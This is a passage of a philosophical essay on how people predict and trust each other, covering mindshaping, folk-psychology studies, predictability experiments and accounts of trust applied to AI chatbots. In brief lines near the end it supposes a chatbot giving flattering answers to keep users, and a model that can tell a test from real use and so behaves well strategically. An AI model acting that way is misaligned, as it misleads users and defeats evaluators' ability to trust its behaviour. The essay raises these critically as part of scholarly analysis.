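On Thursday, Sam sees Nora walk up to the manager's door, stop and walk away. She may have lost her nerve, she may intend to speak but believe that the manager is on the phone, or she may have come about something else. All of these explanations fit what she did, and Sam could add others indefinitely. He also cannot predict what Nora will do just from knowing what she wants. Even if he knew for certain that she wanted to keep her promise, she might stay silent on Friday because she believed that someone else had already told the manager.

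In *What Is Mindshaping?*, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this the holism problem. Behaviour depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires, so any finite set of observations fits infinitely many combinations of them. He argues that neither theory theory nor simulation theory explains how people find the right combination quickly enough to act on it. Theory theory's general principles apply only "other things being equal", and Sam can't check all the other things by Friday. If he simulates Nora instead, he has to decide which pretended beliefs to start from.

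He could start from his own. Huebner (2013), reviewing Zawidzki's book *Mindshaping*, explains why Zawidzki thinks this isn't good enough. People can reasonably assume that others are like them where evolution has closely tied a goal to the means of achieving it, as with backing away from a cliff edge. They have much less reason to assume that others share their abstract beliefs, such as Nora's views on what employees owe their employers.

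Pierre Jacob questions whether there is a problem at all. In *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* (International Cognition and Culture Institute), he discusses a standard test for young children in which a puppet called Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and a second puppet, Anne, moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for it, most children over about four choose the basket. Zawidzki points out that someone might have told Sally about the move while she was away, and he suggests that a child who really understood belief would hesitate before answering. Jacob replies that people don't have to rule out every alternative to be entitled to a belief about someone else's mind, just as they are entitled to believe what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable.

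Jacob is right that Sam may form an opinion about Nora without ruling out every other possibility. But eyesight entitles people to their beliefs because it is reliable. If snap judgements about other people are reliable too, there must be a reason the first interpretation that comes to mind is so often correct, and Zawidzki wants to explain it.

In *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* (2018), Uwe Peters offers one possible reason, which is that stereotypes narrow the search. An observer who knows that someone is a nurse or a teenager immediately finds some interpretations more likely than others. Peters cites research by the psychologist Lee Jussim, who argues that many stereotypes are accurate because people notice real differences between groups, and that stereotypes mostly haven't created those differences. If Jussim is right, stereotypes would solve part of the problem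 without people having to shape each other's minds. But this doesn't explain why members of a group are alike, and for nurses, training is an obvious part of the answer.

### Mindshaping

Zawidzki's own solution is that people are easy to interpret because other people have made them so. From birth, children imitate those around them in fine detail, receive instruction and learn to follow norms. As adults, they keep adjusting their behaviour to fit roles their community recognises. Zawidzki calls all of this mindshaping. It leads people to find the same facts relevant and to prefer similar outcomes, so Sam can ignore most of the possible explanations for what Nora did at the manager's door. Zawidzki thinks this is also why people are so good at taking the intentional stance towards one another, since they have learned to attend to similar information and to agree on what counts as a sensible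 way of getting what they want.

Huebner traces the idea to Nietzsche, who wrote that before people could make promises, something had to make them "uniform, like among like, regular, and accordingly predictable". This uniformity may be only on the surface. W. V. Quine compared people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs that branch differently inside each one.

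McGeer defends a similar position, which she calls the regulative view of folk psychology, and explains it by comparison with chess. Beginners learn to play partly by letting other players correct them. As they improve, they begin to see what their opponents are planning, which someone who doesn't play can't do. If an opponent moves a bishop straight ahead, an experienced player objects to the move rather than revising her theory of how bishops move.

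McGeer argues that people treat each other in much the same way. They learn norms about what to believe on given evidence, what to value and how to act on both, and they correct one another when someone breaks these norms. If Nora says nothing on Friday, Sam will ask her why, as well as lowering his estimate of how often she keeps promises. Nora knows he will ask, so his expectation puts some pressure on her to speak.

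As evidence, McGeer points to cases in which people share less of this practice. They understand squirrels less well than they understand each other, although human behaviour is far more complicated. They misread nods and bows in unfamiliar cultures. She also notes that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other, which she thinks is hard to explain if folk psychology is just a skill that one group has and the other lacks. These observations fit her view, but they don't clearly favour it over simulation theory. If Sam predicts others by using his own mind as a model, he should also have trouble predicting those whose minds work differently, and they should have trouble predicting him.

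The mindshaping account comes in weaker and stronger versions. In *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, Mason Westfall writes that hardly anyone would deny that people influence each other's minds. The most radical claim is that people try to work out each other's thoughts only when an interaction has gone wrong. Westfall assumes a moderate version, in which people regularly shape one another's beliefs, desires and emotions, and also make themselves more predictable because they know that others reward conformity and punish deviance.

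Sam can therefore predict Nora as well as he does only if she belongs to a community that enforces norms he shares. This account gives shared social experience a larger role than the others do, but the experience it requires is more local than Bailey's "same human experience". Looking someone in the eye can express honesty in one place and disrespect in another, so two people can both have human upbringings and still misread each other.

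An agent raised outside every human community would lack the advantage of shared norms, but McGeer doesn't conclude that it would be unpredictable. People could still take the intentional stance towards it, as they do with the squirrel. They might predict it better if it could learn their norms later, as an immigrant does. It would also have to accept correction, since McGeer regards willingness to be corrected as more important than being able to manage alone.

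### The bootstrapping problem

If people can interpret each other only after shaping each other, it is hard to see how the shaping began. A parent who wants to correct a child's reasoning seems to need some idea of what the child is thinking. Zawidzki calls this the bootstrapping problem and describes it as the main challenge to his view.

His answer, as Huebner reports it, starts with simpler abilities that don't require attributing beliefs. Experiments suggest that infants treat people, hands, boxes and even teddy bears as having goals, and expect them to take the most efficient route to those goals. Other primates police their social hierarchies, including who may feed or mate, without sophisticated mindreading (working out another's thoughts). Early humans could have started from abilities like these. As copying, teaching and punishment made them more alike, more ambitious guesses about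 each other's beliefs would have become more reliable.

Work on child development lends this some support. In *Symposium mindshaping* (2026), for a meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Ildikó Király describes how imitation and teaching allow people to cooperate without considering each other's thoughts. Children even copy steps that serve no obvious purpose. A child who copies an adult's needless tap on a jar's lid before opening it becomes a little more like the adult, without either having to guess what the other believes.

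Huebner finds the general idea plausible but would describe the stages differently. He thinks ordinary learning from rewards and punishments, which humans share with many animals, could explain more of the early development, and that language and some form of culture probably came before the more sophisticated kinds of mindshaping. He also criticises Zawidzki for relying on group selection, the contested idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups survive.

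Peters accepts that people shape each other but rejects Zawidzki and McGeer's suggestion that shaping comes first. He argues that when adults attribute beliefs and desires to each other, shaping and mindreading depend on one another. Suppose Nora says "I'll tell him on Friday" while looking miserably at the floor. If Sam decides that she isn't really committed, he won't treat her as though she were. He has to notice her doubts before he can hold her to the right commitments.

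Peters also argues that people are better at encouraging a quality in someone when they believe that person already has it. In a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller and colleagues, one group of children heard repeatedly that they should be tidy, while another heard that they were tidy. The first group littered slightly less for a while, then went back to their old habits. The second group's littering fell sharply and stayed low. Similarly, teachers who feel certain that a pupil is unusually able have more influence on that pupil than teachers who are less sure. Peters concludes that an expectation works best when one person sincerely holds it and the other can tell, both of which take some mindreading.

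The littering experiment supports only part of this. The children's experimental group determined whether they were told they were tidy, regardless of what the speaker believed. So appearing to believe it may be enough, although Peters replies that people find it hard to keep up a pretence. His argument is also about people who can already attribute beliefs and desires, so it doesn't refute Zawidzki's account of how the process started.

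If Peters is right, training an outsider in human norms would not be enough, because people would also need some way to tell whether it had really adopted a norm, as Sam does when he watches Nora's face. The outsider would also learn more easily if it could tell which expectations people seriously meant.

### Predicting people without considering their beliefs

Sam may predict what Nora will do without thinking about her beliefs at all. He might just say that she always does what she says she will, or that a team leader has to report mistakes. Kristin Andrews (2015) argues in *The Folk Psychological Spiral* that much everyday prediction is like this. She lists ten methods that people use to understand each other, including personality traits, past behaviour, stereotypes, social roles, norms, moods and the demands of the situation. Mindreading is only one of the ten, and she thinks people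 need it for prediction mainly in unusual cases, when the other methods have failed.

Norms often predict only a range of behaviour. In a grocery shop, customers may take a basket or a trolley, or just look around, but they won't sing an aria or knock over a display of tinned tomatoes. Nobody can predict from these norms what a particular customer will buy. Habits can support more specific predictions. If Putri has drunk tea every morning for a year, her friends will expect her to drink it tomorrow, and they will wonder what is wrong if she refuses. They would be much less surprised by a refusal if they had seen her drink tea only five times.

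Nora's awkward promise may be one of the unusual cases, since her habit of keeping her word now conflicts with an ambition that Sam has never seen tested. Andrews would expect him to start considering what Nora thinks and wants. If Nora then fails to speak, she and Sam will probably talk about it, and Andrews argues that such conversations make later predictions easier. In Andrews's example, she arrives late for a meeting and blames the traffic. Her colleagues accept this, but they expect her to allow for the traffic now that she knows about it, so the same excuse won't work for long. If she says instead that she stopped for coffee because she thought the first items didn't concern her, they can tell her that they do, and she can't use that excuse again.

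This gives Bailey a better reason to value the human driver's explanation after the crash, because other people will hold the driver to what he said.

Several of Andrews's methods would work on an agent raised outside human society. Anyone who watched it long enough could learn its habits, if it had any and its circumstances didn't change too much. Roles and norms would help people predict the agent only if it had some reason to follow them. If it explained a failure, people would have to see what it did next to know whether the explanation had committed it to anything.

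## Whether people need shared experience to predict each other

Bailey's third premise is that people can largely anticipate each other because they share human experience. Researchers can test fairly easily whether people anticipate each other, by asking them what someone else thinks or will do next and checking their answers. It is much harder to show that shared experience is the reason. People who grew up together usually also know each other's habits, live under the same laws and have similar incentives, and any of these might explain why they predict each other well.

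### Routine conduct and individual choices

A driver who sees someone step onto a pedestrian crossing can predict with some confidence that they will walk to the other side. She doesn't need to know where they are going or what they think of pineapple on pizza, an example from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Knowing the pedestrian well would hardly improve her prediction. People often treat each other as though they were following a script, and at a crossing nearly everybody does follow it.

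Opinions are harder to predict. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and asked them again two weeks later (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. A friend who used someone's first answers to predict the second ones would therefore have been wrong about a fifth of the time.

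By ignoring passing moods, an observer could predict a person's answers somewhat more reliably than the person repeats them. Suppose a woman would say on nine days out of ten that she trusts the courts, and on the tenth that she doesn't. Her answers on two different days will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but someone who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Even so, people's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict their answers, whatever experience they share.

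An observer who knew nothing about a participant could get 59.3% of their survey answers right by choosing the most common answer to each question. Park and colleagues measured how much better a language model could do with information about the individual (the revised version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5). When the model had only facts such as a participant's age, race and political party, it predicted 60.4% of answers correctly. With the transcript of a two-hour interview about the participant's life, it got 69.4%, and adding the participant's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8%. Some of the improvement came from ordinary inferences, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

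No participant tried to predict another's answers, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have done better than the model. But the model, which had no body or childhood, closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the participants' consistency in repeating their own answers. It had learned from a great deal of human writing, which may be why it could use the interviews.

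The interviews didn't help predict what people did with money. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and the language model's error was between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information it was given. A smaller model trained on other participants' choices had a lower error, 0.24, but it made the same prediction for nearly everyone.

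Claude's predictions were too close to the choices that would earn a player the most money. An observer taking the intentional stance would make the same mistake by assuming that the players only wanted money.

Forecasts of how people's lives will turn out are also surprisingly inaccurate, whether they come from human experts or algorithms (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including whether a family would face eviction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the teams' data as 6%. A forecaster who knew nothing about the families could therefore be right about 94% of the time by predicting that none would be evicted.

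However, poor forecasts of this kind are weak evidence against Bailey. Whether a family loses its home depends on the landlord, the local job market and luck, as well as on how the family behaves. Someone who knew exactly how the parents would act in every situation could still get the forecast wrong, because they wouldn't know which situations would arise.

Survey questions also make people look less predictable than they are in daily life, because researchers choose questions on which people differ. Bailey's claim that people can largely anticipate each other is right about conduct that norms keep within narrow limits, such as paying before leaving a shop, but it is much less true of individual opinions and choices. His self-driving car example involves both kinds of prediction. Passengers can expect almost any human driver to brake for a child, but would have much more trouble predicting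 which drivers would risk their own lives by swerving.

### Imagining someone else's point of view

If people predict each other by simulation, it seems they should become more accurate when they try harder to imagine the other person's position. About 68% of the 336 online workers surveyed in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) thought that people would do better on tests of understanding others if they imagined themselves in the other person's position.

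In 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to adopt another person's perspective and gave others no such instruction. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies and predicting which activities a spouse would prefer. The instruction didn't consistently improve accuracy on any of these tasks. If anything, it made participants slightly less accurate overall, and it occasionally made them more confident. In a final experiment, participants became more accurate when they could learn the other person's views by talking to them.

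These results don't refute simulation theory, since participants given no instruction may have been simulating anyway. The instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, but it didn't help because what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

Sometimes a person's own point of view is the best guide to someone else's. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married people tried to predict each other's preferences. They would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their spouse always agreed with them. This is good evidence that similarity can help with prediction, as simulation theory requires. It doesn't show where the similarity came from, because people tend to marry someone similar and then live together for years.

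Shared experience is also quite limited, even among humans. In Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, Epley argues that someone who has never been poor, suicidally depressed or in solitary confinement won't understand these conditions any better by imagining them, and may understand them less well. This supports Bailey's view that experience matters, but it counts against his idea that all humans have the same experience. It also suggests that people can learn about experiences they haven't had by asking those who have, provided that the speaker is honest and they share a language.

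### Punishment in different societies

An ideal test of Bailey's explanation would randomly assign people to grow up together or apart, then give them equal practice at predicting each other and equal reason to get it right. Nobody can run this experiment, so researchers compare people whose experience already differs.

Economists often compare societies using a public goods game. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and can put any number of them into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everybody contributes everything, each player gets 40 coins. A player who keeps his 20 while the others contribute theirs ends up with 50 and leaves them with 30 each. In some versions, players can then pay to punish others by reducing their earnings.

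In some cultures, players punish those who hold back, which limits free riding. In others, free riders punish too, which researchers call antisocial punishment, and cooperation suffers (Fatas and Mateu, 2015, *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*). A player from a place where only free riders get fined would not expect a fine for being generous, despite a normal human upbringing. This fits the mindshaping account, on which people learn to predict those who share their particular norms. But these experiments recorded what players did, not what they expected others to do, so they don't show how badly a newcomer would predict the local players or how many rounds the newcomer would need to learn.

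The players' incentives matter as well as their culture. Fatas and Mateu ran their experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the ordinary game, it damaged cooperation, as it had in earlier studies. They then changed the rules so that the smallest contribution determined the whole group's result, so a player could no longer profit by holding back while others gave. Under these rules, participants punished each other significantly less, and the option to punish raised contributions substantially. The players came from the same culture in both games, so culture alone can't explain how they behaved. An observer from elsewhere who understood the rules might have predicted at least some of the change.

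Comparisons between countries can also be read in more than one way. Societies with more antisocial punishment usually have less cooperation, but *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that this is only a correlation. Antisocial punishment might discourage cooperation, or low cooperation might encourage antisocial punishment. In the paper's experiments, which varied the level of cooperation, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the reverse of the pattern across countries.

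### Autistic and non-autistic people

McGeer supported her view of folk psychology partly by pointing to the trouble autistic and non-autistic people have understanding each other. Damian Milton calls this the double empathy problem. *The social self* describes it as a breakdown in mutual understanding that can happen between any two people but is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

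A 2020 experiment by Catherine Crompton and colleagues seemed to confirm that shared experience helps people understand each other. They arranged people in chains of eight and told the first person a story, which each person passed on to the next. As Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) describe in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, chains of autistic people preserved the story as well as chains of non-autistic people did, while chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people lost significantly more of it.

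A larger test did not reproduce the loss in mixed chains. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* reports that 311 people passed on a story as in the earlier study, and that the autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups did equally well. The university presents this as confirming the earlier study, but it confirms only that autistic people communicate effectively with each other. The earlier evidence for a mutual problem was that mixed chains did worse, and in this test they did not.

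Wilks and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 310 people and a task that depended less on language. The first person in each chain watched a video of someone twisting a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog, then showed the next person how to do it. The researchers counted how many of the toy's 24 pieces ended up in the right place. They had predicted that mixed chains would do worse, but found no difference. They suggest that mismatched communication styles may matter less for a visual task, or that participants varied so much within each group that any effect was hard to see. The larger story experiment weakens the first explanation, because mixed chains did no worse on its verbal task either.

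Evidence from faces is also mixed. *Do you feel me?* reports a study in which non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than of non-autistic people, as might be expected if people struggle to understand those unlike them. But autistic observers were equally poor at recognising the autistic expressions, so being similar gave them no advantage.

In the larger story experiment, people preferred dealing with others like themselves, even though they passed on information just as well in mixed groups. Someone who judged by how comfortable a conversation felt would have overestimated how much similarity mattered for passing on information.

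All this weakens McGeer's example, but it can't settle Bailey's claim. The adults in these experiments passed on a story, which is different from predicting what someone will do. They also shared a language and had grown up among other people, even if their experience of it was different. So the results suggest that people can cooperate across a real difference in how they communicate, but don't show how people would manage with an agent that had no social upbringing.

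### Children, dogs and macaques

Animals are a harder test because they share less with the people observing them. Donnier, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Experience has a limited effect on humans’ ability to predict the outcome*, showed 77 people videos of two children, two dogs or two Barbary macaques (a kind of monkey). Each video lasted two to five seconds and stopped just before the pair interacted. Participants had to say whether the encounter would be aggressive, playful or neutral, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

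Some participants had spent more than a year in almost daily contact with children, dogs or primates, and others had no such experience. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three kinds of outcome.

| Videos | Participants with experience of that kind of animal or of children | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 66% | 66% |
| Dogs | 54% | 55% |
| Macaques | 82% | 67% |

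People with no special knowledge of monkeys predicted them about as well as they predicted children, despite having no shared social experience with monkeys. People who worked with primates did better, which suggests that familiarity can make up for a lack of shared experience. But they had chosen that work and may have been unusually good observers to begin with.

The comparison between species is rough, because some sets of videos may have been easier than others. Macaques are also primates, and an angry macaque's face and posture may resemble an angry person's closely enough for an observer to recognise the anger. However, a related experiment, *Context and prediction matter for the interpretation of social interactions across species*, found that participants predicted neutral encounters better for humans than for dogs or monkeys.

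People have lived with dogs for at least 30,000 years, yet participants in Donnier's study recognised only about four in ten of the dog encounters that were about to turn aggressive. Dog owners and others with dog experience did hardly better than the rest. In the related experiment, predictions of aggression between dogs were worse than chance. People with experience of a species were more confident about predicting its behaviour, but confidence wasn't reliably linked to accuracy. Living with another species apparently doesn't guarantee learning to predict its behaviour, perhaps because most owners seldom see a dog fight and so get little chance to correct their mistakes.

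These clips test predictions a few seconds ahead, from posture and movement. They don't show whether people could predict what a macaque would do next week, or how it would act in a situation new to it. Nora's promise is that kind of case, where shared norms would be most useful.

### Human players and scripted agents

Jha and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to comparing people with machines. They used a simple computer game in which a player moves around a grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten short programs to play it, such as one that patrols the edge of the grid clockwise and one that carries a green block towards a corner. Then they asked ten people to play the same ten routines in their own way, without seeing the code.

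Another 25 people watched a human player's first 20 moves and predicted the next five. In a separate study with the same set-up, people predicted the moves of the scripted agents. All the predictors had already seen three other recordings of the same player or agent. The researchers also tested their own prediction program, ROTE. It uses a language model to write many small programs that could explain the moves so far, gives more weight to those that fit, and runs them to predict the next moves.

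ROTE's best version predicted about 52% of the scripted agents' moves and 33% of the human players' moves. Guessing at random among the six possible actions would be right about 17% of the time. Jha and colleagues chart the human predictors' accuracy but don't give the numbers. They report that ROTE was not significantly worse than people at predicting scripted agents, and that it predicted human players as accurately as people did. If people's scores were close to ROTE's in both cases, people also predicted scripted agents much more accurately than they predicted other humans.

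The scripted agents were probably easier to predict because they were more consistent. A person patrolling clockwise gets bored and takes wrong turns, but a program repeats the same route every time. In this game, that consistency helped the predictors more than the life experience they shared only with the human players.

The experiment also tests the role of shared experience more directly. ROTE is no more like a human player than like a scripted agent. If being human gave people a special advantage in predicting humans, they should have beaten ROTE by more when the players were human. Jha and colleagues report no such advantage. This test is weak, because a small study can easily miss a modest difference and the conditions weren't quite equal. People had the extra recordings and predicted only five moves ahead, whereas ROTE predicted up to ten. The language model inside ROTE had also learned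 from human writing and code.

People predicted some of the human players' routines better than ROTE did, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE did better on repetitive ones, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down. This would make sense if people look for a goal and work out how the player will pursue it. That method would also work on a scripted agent with the same goal, so it doesn't depend on the player having a human upbringing. But the goals in this game were easy to recognise, and patrolling a grid doesn't involve loyalty, embarrassment or fear. Shared experience might well help more where those affect what people do.

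A scripted agent isn't always easy to predict either. In repeated games of rock, paper, scissors against computer opponents, people quickly exploited simple habits, such as always playing rock after paper. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* reports that they struggled when the opponent's next move depended on a more complicated sequence of earlier ones. These opponents also followed rules, but people couldn't work out the rules just by watching.

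## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People can predict what someone will do, and rely on that prediction, without trusting him, as they might with a habitual liar. Most philosophers agree that trust is more than reliance, but they disagree about what else it requires. On some accounts, an AI system could earn trust without anything like a human upbringing, while on others, nobody can properly trust an AI system at all.

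### Betrayal and disappointment

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They had excellent evidence about when he would appear, but he had promised them nothing and might not even have known they were watching.

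People can also keep relying on someone after they stop trusting them. Baier imagines a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers who have no other shop may keep buying there because they expect the new security guards to deter poisoners and the owner to protect his profits. They may also trust the owner not to want them harmed. Ordinary dealings often mix trust and reliance.

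The philosopher Nancy Potter gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, many philosophers would call him reliable but not trustworthy. If the women know why he behaves well, he can disappoint but not betray them.

This matters for prediction as well as for how people feel afterwards. The employer's good conduct will last only as long as his fear. If a court weakened the law, someone would need to know his motive to expect a change, because his record alone would suggest that he would carry on as before. A colleague who treated the women well out of respect could have the same record but behave quite differently once the law changed. An observer of the medical AI had the same difficulty, because its record didn't show which of several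 beliefs lay behind it.

Trust also leaves the other person some discretion. Parents who trust a babysitter don't write instructions for every minute of the evening, but they expect him to understand roughly what they have left in his care. In Baier's example of a failure, a well-meaning babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Parents could reduce the risk by watching him on a camera, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry notes that, beyond a certain point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. Close supervision of AI may therefore make it safer to rely on without making it an object of trust.

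### What a trustee needs

Suppose Leila asks a chatbot whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, and plans to act on the answer. She could have asked her pharmacist instead. The main accounts of trust differ about what she would be counting on in each case.

Baier thinks Leila would be counting on the pharmacist's goodwill towards her. Karen Jones, in her early work, added that Leila would expect the pharmacist to be moved by the thought that Leila was counting on her. A chatbot can write a warm and careful reply, but that doesn't show that Leila's health matters to the chatbot. If nothing matters to it, it has no goodwill and doesn't meet Baier's condition, even if its advice is better than the pharmacist's.

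Critics doubt that trust always needs goodwill, since people trust strangers without assuming that the strangers feel anything for them. Relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust either, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Jones later abandoned her own goodwill account because she worried that a definition of goodwill broad enough to cover every case would be "a meaningless catchall". So an AI's lack of goodwill doesn't settle whether it can be trusted.

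Self-interest can also give someone a reason to be trustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness* (Hardin, 2002) describes trust as "encapsulated interest". On this view, Leila can trust the pharmacist if the pharmacist values their continuing relationship and so has her own reasons to take Leila's interests seriously. The chatbot has no obvious stake in whether Leila comes back, but the company that runs it does.

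However, that company would be a problematic trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with a variation on the sexist employer example, in which he treats the women well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to keep them, but he can ignore any that they don't know he is neglecting. Similarly, a company can keep Leila as a customer by giving her pleasant answers, as long as she never discovers which ones were wrong.

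Katherine Hawley's account of trust does not depend on motives. To trust someone to do something, she argues, is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers without trusting the person to bring them, because that person has made no commitment to do so. Commitments can be unspoken, and can come with a job. The pharmacist has one to Leila whether or not she likes her. On this account, even Potter's employer, who acts out of fear, is trustworthy in one respect if he meets his commitment to treat his staff fairly.

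If the chatbot writes that it will always warn Leila about dangerous combinations, it has produced the words of a promise. But it may have no record of them in her next conversation, and it cannot make amends if it fails to warn her. The company's published claims about the product are easier to recognise as commitments. Hawley's account also has difficulty explaining some cases of trust between people. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor in the water after a shipwreck who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers did their duty and he felt betrayed, although they had kept their only commitment.

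In the remaining accounts, trust differs from reliance in what the truster expects. Richard Holton says that to trust someone is to treat them as a responsible person and to be ready to feel betrayed by them. Margaret Urban Walker adds that trusting people involves expecting them to act as they should, as well as predicting what they will do. This is close to Bailey's second premise. Like Hawley, Walker allows the trustee to have many motives, including fear of penalties. Later versions, by Jones and by Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, require the trustee to treat being counted on as a reason to act.

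A chatbot can partly meet this last condition. If Leila writes that she will take both medicines tonight unless the chatbot warns her not to, her reliance may lead it to check more carefully or tell her to ring a pharmacist. It is less clear whether the chatbot has treated her reliance as a reason or only continued a pattern from its training. Holton's version is harder to meet because it presupposes someone to hold responsible. Leila might well feel betrayed by bad advice, but that wouldn't show that the feeling is appropriate towards a chatbot.

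### Artefacts and obligations

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Ryan accepts that AI meets three conditions for trust: people can have confidence in it, it can be competent, and they can be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that AI can't act from goodwill because it has no feelings. It also can't meet or violate a normative expectation, because nobody can hold it morally responsible. People can only predict its behaviour, which Ryan calls reliance. He therefore wants the European Commission's expert group on AI to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

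The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not go through a red light, even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. He says that he would feel let down, but concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair because the program left the robot no alternative.

Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers escape blame. Companies might well try this, but more than one party can be responsible for the same mistake, as a hospital and its surgeon both are when the surgeon makes an error. This danger is a good reason to write liability laws carefully, but it doesn't show that an AI system could never have obligations. Ryan was discussing AI for specific tasks. Today's language models handle a far wider range, although versatility alone doesn't give them feelings or make them responsible.

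Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reply that accounts based on goodwill or character are too closely modelled on people. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts have obligations because they have functions. Some functions come from design. A knife is for cutting because its maker intended it to cut. Other functions need no designer and come from the history that explains why things of that kind still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so and kept their owners alive.

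Simion and Kelp use the second kind of function to deal with bad design. Suppose a cancer-detection system works exactly as designed, but its designers left out the ability to recognise the most common tumours. Nobody would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp explain that such systems continue to exist because they find tumours, so this one fails to meet an obligation that overrides its design. A system's obligations also vary with its function. A program that scores loan applicants should be able to explain a rejection, so that the applicant knows what to improve, but a diagnostic system may be obliged to explain much less to patients.

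Simion and Kelp's account almost reverses Baier's example. A town clock could be trustworthy because its function is to tell the time, while Kant had no obligation to anyone to keep to his morning routine. People who think that only a person can betray them will take this as a sign that Simion and Kelp are describing something other than trustworthiness. The account does, however, distinguish a system that does what it ought to do from one that merely behaves regularly.

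A harder problem is deciding what a chatbot's function is. If flattering answers bring users back, flattery helps explain why the product survives, so it might count as part of working properly. Simion and Kelp could reply that only real benefits to users create functions of this kind, but someone would have to decide what benefits users, and they couldn't do that from the system's history alone.

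In *Honesty and Its Limits* (November 2026), Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward define an honest act as one that gives another person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in what they are doing together. They see trusting as a way of treating someone as a person, and they are not convinced that a tool can have the commitments or obligations on which trustworthiness depends. But they don't rule out every AI system. They compare Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", whose design is meant to prevent it from being an agent, with Anthropic's Claude, whose constitution describes it in personal terms. Scientist AI could be neither honest nor dishonest, so its designers should argue that it is reliable, as a calculator is. Calling Claude a possible target of trust is at least consistent, whether or not Anthropic is right to regard it that way.

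People need to know what standards to expect an AI system to follow. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about evidence against her client isn't being dishonest, though a friend who held back the same information might be. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that people use chatbots as friends, doctors, research assistants and legal advisers, sometimes in the same conversation, and nobody has settled which role's standards apply. A user may think she is consulting something like a pharmacist while the chatbot answers as if she were just curious. A driverless taxi has less of this problem because people already know what a taxi is for.

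The paper also gives a reason not to infer trustworthiness from good behaviour. In one of its examples, Melanie repeatedly helps a man so that he will trust her and she can later steal his money. Each kind act on its own gives him some reason to trust her, but as part of her plan it is a reason to distrust her. The same caution applies to a model that can tell a test from real use.

Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, argues that much of this dispute comes from treating trust as a single thing. In his view it takes many forms, all of which dispose people to rely on each other. If so, people can trust AI, and the useful question is whether they should. The word then matters less, but the distinction still matters, because Leila needs to know whether good advice will continue when it no longer suits whoever provides it.

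### The people behind a system

Ryan accepts that people can trust the organisations that build and run AI. When someone buys a lamp on eBay, he says, they rely on the website and its recommendation software, but they can trust the company to deal with fraud. Passengers who receive poor service on a flight may likewise resent the airline without blaming any particular employee. Ryan sees no more reason to say that customers trust a company's software than to say that they trust each of its employees.

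*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes trust in AI as trust in relationships that AI mediates. It draws partly on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. The paper criticises the idea that developers can build trustworthiness into a product and certify it. An explanation may satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to the patient it concerns, and people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust a system that passes every check. So the paper calls for developers to work with communities over long periods, starting at the design stage.

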